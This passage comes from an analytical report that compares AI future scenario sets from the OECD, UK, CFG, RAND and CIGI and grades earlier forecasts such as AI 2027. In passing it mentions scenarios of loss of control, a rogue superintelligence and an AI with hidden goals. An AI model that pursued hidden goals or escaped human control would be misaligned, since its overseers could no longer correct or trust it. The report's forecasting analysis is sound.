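| Who controls AI | Unsaid | From a few firms to many developers | One dominant developer or several | One actor, several or almost anyone | Many developers, a few, one or nobody |
| Adoption | Mostly unsaid | From limited to extensive | Slow in Plateau, part of daily life in Big AI | Rapid where described | Widespread, but uneven in Precarious Precipice |
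| Misuse | Unsaid | Part of every scenario | Drives one ending | Mainly in The Wild Frontier | Mainly in AI Stall and Precarious Precipice |
| Loss of control | Unsaid | A severe risk in Take-Off | A risk if AI outgrows its safeguards | Dangerous malfunctions in The Wild Frontier | The subject of Rogue ASI |
| International relations | Unsaid | From rivalry to cooperation | From trade disputes to an arms race | The main subject | Arms races and possible war |

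All five sets include a future in which AI matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Four also include slow progress, but RAND's set leaves it out because it assumes that AGI is possible.

The comparison also shows where a scenario from one set could fill a gap in another. The UK set has no scenario in which AI takes off and stays under control, but a department that needs one could adapt CIGI's Hyperpower or RAND's The New '90s. CFG could borrow from RAND or CIGI a future in which China alone leads, since CFG's exclusion rules, read literally, allow that future only with a safety agreement.

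Some futures appear in only one set. For example, only the OECD's set varies the mix of AI abilities in detail. Its variants include an AI that is creative but forgetful, and one that works well on a computer but poorly in a robot. A planner in a care home or a warehouse might learn more from these variants than from the main scenarios.

A future that all the sets leave out is harder to find, because the evaluator has to think of it first. One possible example is a future in which most people come to believe that AI is conscious. CFG considered this as a parameter, with a threshold of half the US population, but dropped it because it seemed to matter mostly for a safety agreement. Cass-Beggs and da Mota mention that a conscious superintelligence might have moral rights, but leave the question out of their exercise. None of the five sets distinguishes its scenarios by this belief, although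 it could affect whether companies are allowed to switch off or sell a system.

### Four versions of slow progress

The summary table doesn't show how individual scenarios differ, so an evaluator should also compare the scenarios that look most alike. The table below compares slow-progress scenarios, one from each of the four sets that include one. "A bright winter" is one of the two endings of CFG's "Plateau".

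| Question | Progress Stalls (OECD) | Slow Burn (UK) | A bright winter (CFG) | AI Stall (CIGI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | About the 2025 level | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Modest gains, then a ceiling | Slightly above the 2026 level |
| Who controls AI | Unsaid | Neither very concentrated nor very open | A few big firms, with open alternatives | Many companies in many countries |
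| Adoption | Continues | Limited | Steady, with time to adapt | Widespread and fast |
| Misuse | Unsaid | Mostly contained | More cybercrime, but no new bioweapon | Serious economic and physical harm |
| International relations | Unsaid | Some cooperation | Trade war, but less talk of an AI arms race | Militaries rapidly adopt AI |

These scenarios describe fairly similar AI capabilities but different consequences. In Slow Burn, slow progress comes with limited adoption and little economic benefit. In AI Stall, almost everyone uses AI because competitors catch up with the leading companies, prices fall, and AI becomes more reliable. A labour ministry might decide it had plenty of time to retrain people if it read only Slow Burn, but would start now if it read only AI Stall.

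Progress Stalls is compatible with the social side of any of the other three, because Hobbs and colleagues describe little beyond the technology. When a set about capability is compared with sets about society, its lack of social detail can be mistaken for agreement. An evaluator who counted the OECD as a fourth source for the view that misuse is manageable would be attributing to it a view it didn't state.

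### Where is misuse?

Misuse drives a story only in CFG's set, and there it drives one ending, Decentralised mayhem, rather than a full scenario. In that ending, hackers bring down retailers, logistics networks and local governments. The UK, RAND and CIGI sets include misuse in scenarios that are mainly about something else. The UK set includes it in the security score of all five worlds. The RAND set puts most of it in The Wild Frontier, alongside malfunctioning AI and competition between states. The CIGI set describes AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism in AI Stall, and warns of similar risks in Precarious Precipice. The OECD's scenarios don't cover misuse.

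The answers also depend on what counts as misuse. CFG defines large-scale misuse as use that the developer didn't intend and causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or a change of more than 3% in election results. By that definition, a company that used its own AI to seize power would not be misusing it. But this is the main danger in Hyperpower, where a small group might use its superintelligence to rule the world permanently. Asking separately about misuse by outsiders and abuse by whoever controls the AI would show that the two sets cover different dangers.

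A story can also fall below the threshold it seems to illustrate. In Decentralised mayhem, American authorities cause billions of dollars in damage by shutting down thousands of hacked servers, but it isn't clear whether the whole wave of attacks would reach the $100 billion threshold. The UK set has no such threshold, so an evaluator can't tell whether the harms in Open Frontier are larger or smaller than those in CFG's story.

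### The same words, different futures

Words for the pace of progress cause the same trouble. In the OECD's Progress Slows, AI can do well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days. In CIGI's Precarious Precipice, AI agents can do tasks that take an expert several hours or days, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota call this rapid progress, at about the pace of 2022 to 2026. An evaluator who went by the labels would match Precarious Precipice with the OECD's Progress Continues, in which AI can handle projects that take about a month. Progress Slows is the closer match on task length, but the two scenarios differ on robots. Precarious Precipice has millions of humanoid robots at work, while in Progress Slows robots remain mostly confined to controlled settings such as warehouses.

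Definitions of "AGI" are even less consistent. Pavel and colleagues require AI to perform any intellectual task that people can. Cass-Beggs and da Mota require human-level performance in most or all relevant cognitive abilities. RAND Europe (2025), in a joint report with CFG, requires only that AI match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work. The OECD's AGI variant also requires human-level physical skills. An AI that could do all intellectual work but couldn't clean a kitchen would meet the first three definitions but not the OECD's.

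End dates also affect the comparison. Some of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted expected fairly slow progress until 2030 but thought AI would reach human level in later decades. That future belongs under Progress Slows in the OECD's set and could still turn into any of RAND's scenarios, which have no end date, so the two sets don't contradict each other about it.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that changing their date from 2030 to 2027 or 2035 would only change how likely each level of capability is. That seems right for capability, but society also needs time to change. AI Stall depends on businesses spending several years adopting existing systems, so a version that ended in 2027 would be a different scenario.

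The sets also start from different dates. CFG finalized its text in April 2025, the OECD used information up to October 2025, and the UK published in June 2026. "Better than today's AI" is therefore a higher standard in the UK set than in CFG's. An evaluator should replace "today" with a date or, preferably, a measured ability.

### How independent are the sets?

Agreement among five sets would be impressive if five teams had worked separately, but these teams share people and sources. The OECD and UK sets have an apparent adviser and some wording in common. Other links are just as easy to document:

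- **The OECD and the UK:** Hobbs and colleagues thank the writing team of the International AI Safety Report for its input. The 2026 edition of that report then adopted the OECD's four trajectories, and the Government Office for Science cites the 2026 edition in its own set.
- **The OECD and CIGI:** Cass-Beggs was head of strategic foresight at the OECD before he joined CIGI. Hobbs and two of his co-authors work in the OECD's foresight unit.
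- **CFG and the UK:** CFG was already using morphological analysis when the UK published its earlier scenarios, and took them as support for that choice.
- **CFG and RAND:** CFG drew on an older RAND study of emerging technology, and later wrote the joint report with RAND Europe.
- **CFG and other AI forecasters:** CFG exchanged informal feedback with the AI 2027 team and regularly met other scenario writers in a group that Convergence Analysis founded.

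Some of these links matter less than they seem. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) published CFG's scenarios before the joint report with RAND Europe appeared in December 2025, so the report can't have shaped them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite the OECD's and CFG's sets, but the citations don't show that they copied anything. They adapted their scenarios from a paper they had sent to participants before their workshop, which took place before either set came out.

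Shared data may be a bigger problem than shared acquaintances. The OECD, UK and CIGI sets all cite METR's measurements of the tasks that AI can finish. Suppose each team had a one-in-five chance of badly misjudging the pace of AI. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong together in only 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases. If all three relied entirely on the same measurement, they would be wrong together in 20% of cases. The chance is presumably somewhere in between, since each team also used other evidence.

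An evaluator can trace each point of agreement to its source and count a shared source only once. When sets share a source, their disagreements are more informative than their agreements. The UK and CIGI teams both used METR's data but reached opposite conclusions about adoption when progress is slow, so that difference probably reflects real uncertainty about how businesses behave.

### Writing AI and society separately

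The OECD's set is awkward to compare with the others because it describes only a technology, while they also describe the world around it. In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) propose writing one set of scenarios about AI and a separate set about the context in which people will use it, which could be the whole world or a single organisation. They would then "inject" each AI scenario into the different contexts and work out what happens.

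Virmajoki and Laakkonen explain the idea with the atomic bomb. The United States first used it in 1945, at the end of World War II, and the Cold War followed. If the physics had been ready in the early 1930s, the bomb would have arrived during the Great Depression, as Hitler rearmed Germany and Japan expanded in Asia. Governments might have used it sooner, or fear of it might have prevented the war. They don't claim to know which, but they argue that a scenario about the bomb alone would be the same whether it arrived in the 1930s or in 1945.

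Their AI example is much smaller. Suppose universities start to break down barriers between disciplines, and software can group related research even when fields use different terms for it. The software could then suggest collaborators who would not otherwise have found each other. In a university where careers still depend on publishing within one field, the same software would presumably have few users.

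The proposal would make existing sets easier to combine. A labour ministry could add the OECD's Progress Accelerates scenario to one scenario about a recession and another about labour shortages. The same AI would compete with people already looking for work during the recession, but might fill jobs nobody wanted during the shortages. The ministry could also update the AI scenarios every year without rewriting its scenarios about the population or the economy.

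One drawback is the number of combinations. Four AI scenarios and four scenarios about society make 16 pairs. Virmajoki and Laakkonen also recommend looking at the short, medium and long term (up to 5 years, 5 to 15, and beyond), which would raise the total to 48. They don't offer a rule for choosing among the combinations, so an analyst would still need a consistency check or a vote.

A deeper difficulty is that AI and society change each other. A scenario about work in 2040 that leaves out AI might assume millions of office jobs that an injected AI scenario would have eliminated by 2032. Society can also affect AI progress. Hobbs and colleagues list a collapse in investment as one way progress could stall, so an analyst who paired Progress Continues with a society whose investors had abandoned AI would have to explain how the progress was funded. Virmajoki and Laakkonen stress this two-way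 influence, but they don't explain how to revise the context after the injection.

The AI half of the proposal also needs replacing. Virmajoki and Laakkonen divide AI into four approaches, based on neural networks, genetics, genealogy and physics. These are families of techniques, and several could succeed at once, so they aren't alternative futures. Virmajoki and Laakkonen also discuss AGI only as a long-term possibility, more than 15 years away, whereas the OECD considers it plausible by 2030. The OECD's trajectories would make a better set to inject, provided the analyst first removes any pair in which the society contradicts the cause of the AI progress.

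## What does hindsight show about earlier sets?

Some AI scenarios are now old enough to compare with what happened. A single outcome outside every scenario in a set is enough to show that the set had a gap. A match proves much less, because a wide enough set will match almost anything. The OECD's four trajectories run from a halt in progress to AI that surpasses people. AI's abilities in 2030 will almost certainly fall in that range, so that match will be weak evidence of how well Hobbs and colleagues understood AI in 2025.

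A vague scenario can't be proved wrong. "Public concern about AI grows", for example, would fit almost any recent year. Specific hypotheses can be valuable even if each one is unlikely, as Eli Lifland argues in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

Most current sets describe 2030, which limits what anyone can check in 2026. Investment, adoption and cooperation between countries could all rise or fall sharply in four years. Capability rarely falls, because developers don't forget how to build a system that works. A scenario in which AI can't write working software in 2030 can therefore already be ruled out, but a scenario in which investors have lost interest by then is still possible.

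### Rules for a fair check

A fair check of earlier scenarios uses the original text and its date, because people tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were. The date also shows what the author already knew. For instance, Abdelwahed and colleagues compared their Polyscene models with wars and shipping crises that came before the models were built.

The author should also fix the thresholds in advance. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, each with a named event, a threshold and a deadline. The next year's report grades them. Of the 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits (48%), 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Counting each partial success as half raises the success rate to 57%.

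Scenario authors rarely make predictions, but they can still set thresholds for the two ends of a range. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) does this for five areas, including video games and mathematics. In each area, it gives AI about an 80% chance of completing one task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of completing a harder one. If those probabilities are right, AI should complete about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. If it completes all ten, the range was probably too low.

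The check has to count misses, and it should also list statements that nobody can grade. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard for an essay of the same name, notes that concrete predictions are the easiest to grade. Any scorecard therefore gives more weight to numbers than to strategic claims, which may matter more.

Finally, the forecast has to be more accurate than a simple trend line. A prediction that next year's AI will be better than this year's will usually be right, but anyone could make it by extending the trend.

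The verdict can also depend on when somebody checks. After the UN's climate panel published its emissions scenarios in 2000, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew by about 3% a year for most of the decade, largely because China burned much more coal. Some researchers warned that emissions were at or above the top of the panel's range. In the 2010s growth slowed to about 1% a year, and emissions ended up well inside the range. The early surge fits Schweizer and Kriegler's finding that the set underrepresented carbon-intensive futures, but a reviewer who assumed the surge would continue would have been wrong about the next decade. The later match is also weak evidence that the set was good, because its 40 scenarios covered such a wide range.

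### The UK's first five worlds

The UK government wrote one set of AI scenarios, replaced it, and published a list of what had changed. The first set was *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science). GO-Science wrote it quickly in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit, dated it January 2024, and published it in April 2025, when much of its evidence was about a year and a half old. GO-Science had warned that some aspects might soon become dated.

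The Government Office for Science matches each new scenario with the most similar old one.

| World of 2023 | What it described | Successor in 2026 | Changed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | AI improves somewhat, but more slowly than many expected, and investors are disappointed | Slow Burn | Access from 1 to 2, adoption from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many owners, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and tools for misuse spread | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 |
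| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Technology firms' narrow AI systems start to replace workers, and the public objects | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Very capable general systems spread fast, and one may be impossible to evaluate fully | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Very capable open-source models cause serious harm through misuse and accidents | Merged into Take-Off | |

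GO-Science added a new scenario, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. In 2023 it had deliberately left out any scenario that was largely benign or favourable.

The parameters lasted better than the worlds. The office decided that its five original parameters still captured the main uncertainties, and made only small changes after reviewers commented. It made job losses a separate parameter and moved constraints, such as a shortage of data or computing power, from the ownership parameter to the capability parameter. The parameters' durability isn't very impressive, because parameters as broad as "capability" and "safety" would suit almost any new technology.

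The change to the "Wild West" world is the clearest sign that events had made the scales outdated. In 2023 the team gave this scenario, in which AI is moderately capable in 2030, a capability score of 3. The office lowered the score to 1 because the scenario now represents a slowdown rather than a continuation, so moderately capable AI had apparently moved from the middle of the range to the bottom.

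A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the office expects less of what it measures. Slow Burn's adoption score fell from 2 to 1 because the scenario now represents the lowest plausible level for 2030, but the new scale starts from a world in which people and businesses already use AI regularly. To tell whether the office had raised or lowered its expectations, a reader would need a fixed measure, such as the share of firms that use AI every week.

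Some of the other changes corrected problems that a reviewer could have found in 2023. The office raised adoption in Transformation Economy because AI can't displace workers widely unless many firms use it. A consistency check would have caught the mismatch. The office also merged the two worlds with advanced AI, partly because they overlapped, and lowered the Knife Edge world's safety score, partly because the old score didn't reflect the scenario's themes.

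By June 2026, one of the 2023 scenarios, AI Disappoints, was clearly out of date. METR's measure of task length had risen 180-fold in two years, and the largest technology firms had more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. AI in 2030 can no longer have only "improved somewhat" since the early 2020s. Investors could still be disappointed, though, and that part of the scenario remains in Slow Burn, which has a market correction in 2028.

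Parts of two other worlds are now out of date. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" relied on narrow systems, but general-purpose models have since become agents that can plan and carry out long tasks. The job losses it described remain possible. The "Wild West" world has partly come true, since the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained model in January 2025 and China went on to lead in open-weight AI. However, the models in that world were only moderately capable, which has proved wrong. Nothing has ruled out either of the worlds with advanced AI.

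Because those two worlds were merged, a department can also no longer use the set to test a policy against highly capable open models. Unpredictable Advanced AI was about very capable models that anyone could download. In Take-Off, the United States controls access to the leading systems, and Open Frontier, where access is widest, has the lowest capability score. Yet China's progress has made highly capable open models more plausible than they were in 2023.

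The record of changes also contains a mistake. The annex lists Slow Burn's new access score as 2, but the scenario lists it as 3. Anyone who checks the set in 2030 will have to decide which score to use.

### "What 2026 looks like"

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published "What 2026 looks like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It is a single story that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its statements about the first three years.

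| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

(The post prints 8 and 6 as the totals for the middle columns, but the rows add up to 9 and 7.)

This is a good record for a story about a technology that hardly anyone used when Kokotajlo wrote it, but the grading was informal. An outside reader scored the story in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Lifland. Lifland had worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027* and didn't review every statement carefully.

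The reader also rated each prediction's difficulty, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something with no trend to go on. Every wrong statement was rated at least 3. This is reassuring about Kokotajlo's judgement, but it also means that the 54% depends on how many easy statements he included. "The hype is building" in 2022 counts as much as a number for the largest training run of 2024.

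That number was about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The reader first marked the prediction as right by comparing it with a model trained with 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 14 times smaller. After a commenter objected, he switched to Grok-2, which is much closer at 3 × 10²⁵. But the prediction was about the largest run of the year, so he should have looked for that run rather than one close to the predicted number.

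Two assessors also disagreed about Kokotajlo's prediction that no models in 2024 would be "substantially bigger" than the previous year's. The reader listed it among the most impressive predictions. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, listed it among the things that didn't happen, because companies did train some bigger models. Neither is clearly wrong, since Kokotajlo never said how much bigger a model had to be to count as "substantially bigger".

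Kokotajlo reviews the essay in Collier's interview. He thinks he was basically wrong about propaganda. He had expected AI to flood politics with it, to the point that liberals and conservatives would use entirely separate technology by 2026. He also overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories, though he says his statements about this weren't quantitative enough to judge properly. He was right that AI assistants would arrive in 2026 but wrong about how, because he expected developers to train them on games such as Diplomacy. Some of his other predictions were too low. For example, he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots, and he now puts the number in the billions.

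Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* jokes that Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier forecast got everything right, then notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as he had predicted. An outside reader had the impression that his technical predictions were more accurate than his predictions about society. If so, that is a problem for most scenario sets, because their parameters are largely social.

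People also choose which old forecasts to grade. Kokotajlo's essay attracted attention because so much of it seemed to have come true, while most 2021 essays about AI have no published score. The 54% is therefore the record of a forecaster people picked after the fact. *AI 2027* is a better test of his method because people started tracking it before they knew how it would turn out.

### How fast is *AI 2027* coming true?

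Many of the statements in *AI 2027* have numbers and dates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded those about 2025 by comparing the actual rate of change with the rate in the story. In the story, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes software problems, rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, or about a fifth of the predicted 13. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story.

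They got their overall figure of 65% by averaging over categories, such as revenue and computing power. Averaging over individual predictions would have given a more flattering 75%, with a median of 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule.

The choice of text made an even larger difference for the length of coding tasks. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the scenario's model. Someone evaluating the model can reasonably use the second figure, but someone evaluating what readers were shown in April 2025 has to use the first.

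Other people have also graded the scenario. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) compares its statements about mid-2025 with events up to that September. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by someone unconnected to the authors, follows 53 predictions. The AI Futures Project updated its own assessment in August 2026.

| Who scored | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Checking in on AI-2027* (outside reader) | Autumn 2025 | About a month behind |
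| Lifland and Kokotajlo (authors) | February 2026 | About 65% of the story's pace |
| *AI 2027 Tracker* (outside reader) | Spring 2026 | 27 of 53 confirmed, ahead or on track |
| AI Futures Project (authors) | August 2026 | About 70–90% of the story's pace |

The first outside reader was more generous than the authors, and concluded that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September. That was wrong about SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was still only 81% at the end of the year. Other forecasters also overestimated this score. Respondents to a survey that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses had expected 88% by then.

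In the tracker, 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) are successes. But nine weren't yet testable, and another 13 were "emerging", which is neither a success nor a failure. The share is 61% without the untestable predictions and 87% without either group. Predictions that came true early also count as successes. *AI 2027* predicted AI with formidable hacking skills in early 2027, and according to the tracker, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached this point about a year sooner. That is alarming, but the predicted date was as wrong as if the skills had arrived a year late.

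The authors' own scores rose from 65% to 70–90%, partly because they removed some old predictions from the count, though AI progress may also have sped up. The removed predictions included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of their worst misses. They disclosed the change, and dropping old data makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but an evaluation of the forecasters should still count the misses.

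The AI Futures Project did report a new miss. It found no sign that by August the Chinese government had brought the country's AI projects together and made computing power a high priority, as it does in the story by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project also doubted that leading companies were as secure against criminals and insiders as the story's OpenBrain.

*AI 2027* looks better when compared with a simple trend. In early 2025, the longest task that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a person about 15 minutes. These are the task lengths that different assumptions would have given for 14 months later.

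| Assumption | Task length after 14 months |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months, the rate the OECD used | 1 hour |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 2.2 hours |
| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% faster | 2.9 hours |
| METR's measurement by May 2026 | 3.1 hours |

On this measure, the forecasters' curves did much better than the older trend, and the one titotal had criticised most was closest. But 14 months is too short to distinguish 2.2 hours from 2.9, especially as METR updated its set of tasks during that time. A curve that reaches infinity can also fit well for years before it goes wrong.

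None of these scores covers the most disputed parts of the story, which are the automation of AI research, superintelligence and the AI's hidden goals. The story places all three in 2027 or later. A forecaster could predict revenue correctly and still be wrong about them.

### Low-end scenarios that have expired

The scenario with the least AI progress is usually the first in a set to become outdated, because AI's abilities keep rising after the set is published. It often describes both a slowdown and the level of ability at which AI stops improving. Once AI passes that level, the scenario as written is false, but the slowdown could still begin later. The following table lists the slowdown and the level separately for three current sets.

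| Scenario | Level | Progress during 2026 | Could the slowdown still happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls (OECD) | About the 2025 level, with software tasks of 4 hours | 12 hours in February | Yes, from a higher level |
| Plateau (CFG) | Modest gains, then a ceiling | Large gains since April 2025, but AI research not yet three times as fast | Yes, if the ceiling is higher |
| Slow Burn (UK) | AI speeds up AI research but doesn't fully automate it | AI speeds up AI research | Yes, since the slowdown starts after 2028 |

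METR's measurement had passed the task length in Progress Stalls by the month the OECD paper came out. The written description by Hobbs and colleagues is harder to refute because it says only that AI can do a range of tasks that take people hours, which is consistent with 12 hours. But the same description says that AI typically needs detailed prompts and substantial human support, whereas the Government Office for Science wrote in June 2026 that AI already operates with high autonomy and surpasses experts in certain domains.

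The OECD's next scenario, Progress Slows, may soon be outdated. In it, AI can complete software tasks of 2 days, or 48 hours, by 2030, which is only two doublings from the 12 hours of February 2026. At one doubling every seven months, AI would reach 48 hours in April 2027, leaving two of the four trajectories for the rest of the decade. Progress Slows would remain accurate only if a slowdown began very soon.

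CFG's Plateau is harder to judge because "modest gains" has no threshold. Task length at 80% reliability grew about twelvefold between early 2025 and May 2026, which few people would call modest. But CFG set a threshold for automated research, a threefold speedup, and the November 2026 estimate for Anthropic by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues was only 1.7. Progress could therefore still level off before AI reaches that threshold, though well above the abilities of April 2025.

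A threshold fixed in advance can also measure the wrong thing. CFG counts an open-weight model as powerful only if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁷ operations. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had run a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. AI had still improved a great deal in that year. Similarly, an open-weight model could become dangerous without crossing CFG's threshold, and an evaluator who checked only the number of operations would record that no powerful open-weight model existed.

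Slow Burn is still possible on this test, but it could become false before its slowdown is due to start. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, AI will pass the scenario's limit on automated research at least a year before progress is supposed to slow.

An author can keep a low-end scenario usable for longer by writing it as a change from a measured level, such as "task length doubles no more than once after December 2026". The author then also has to rewrite the scenario's consequences, because a halt in 2027 would leave governments with far more capable AI than the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario describes. A ministry that has tested its plans only against Progress Stalls still doesn't know how they would fare if progress stopped next year.
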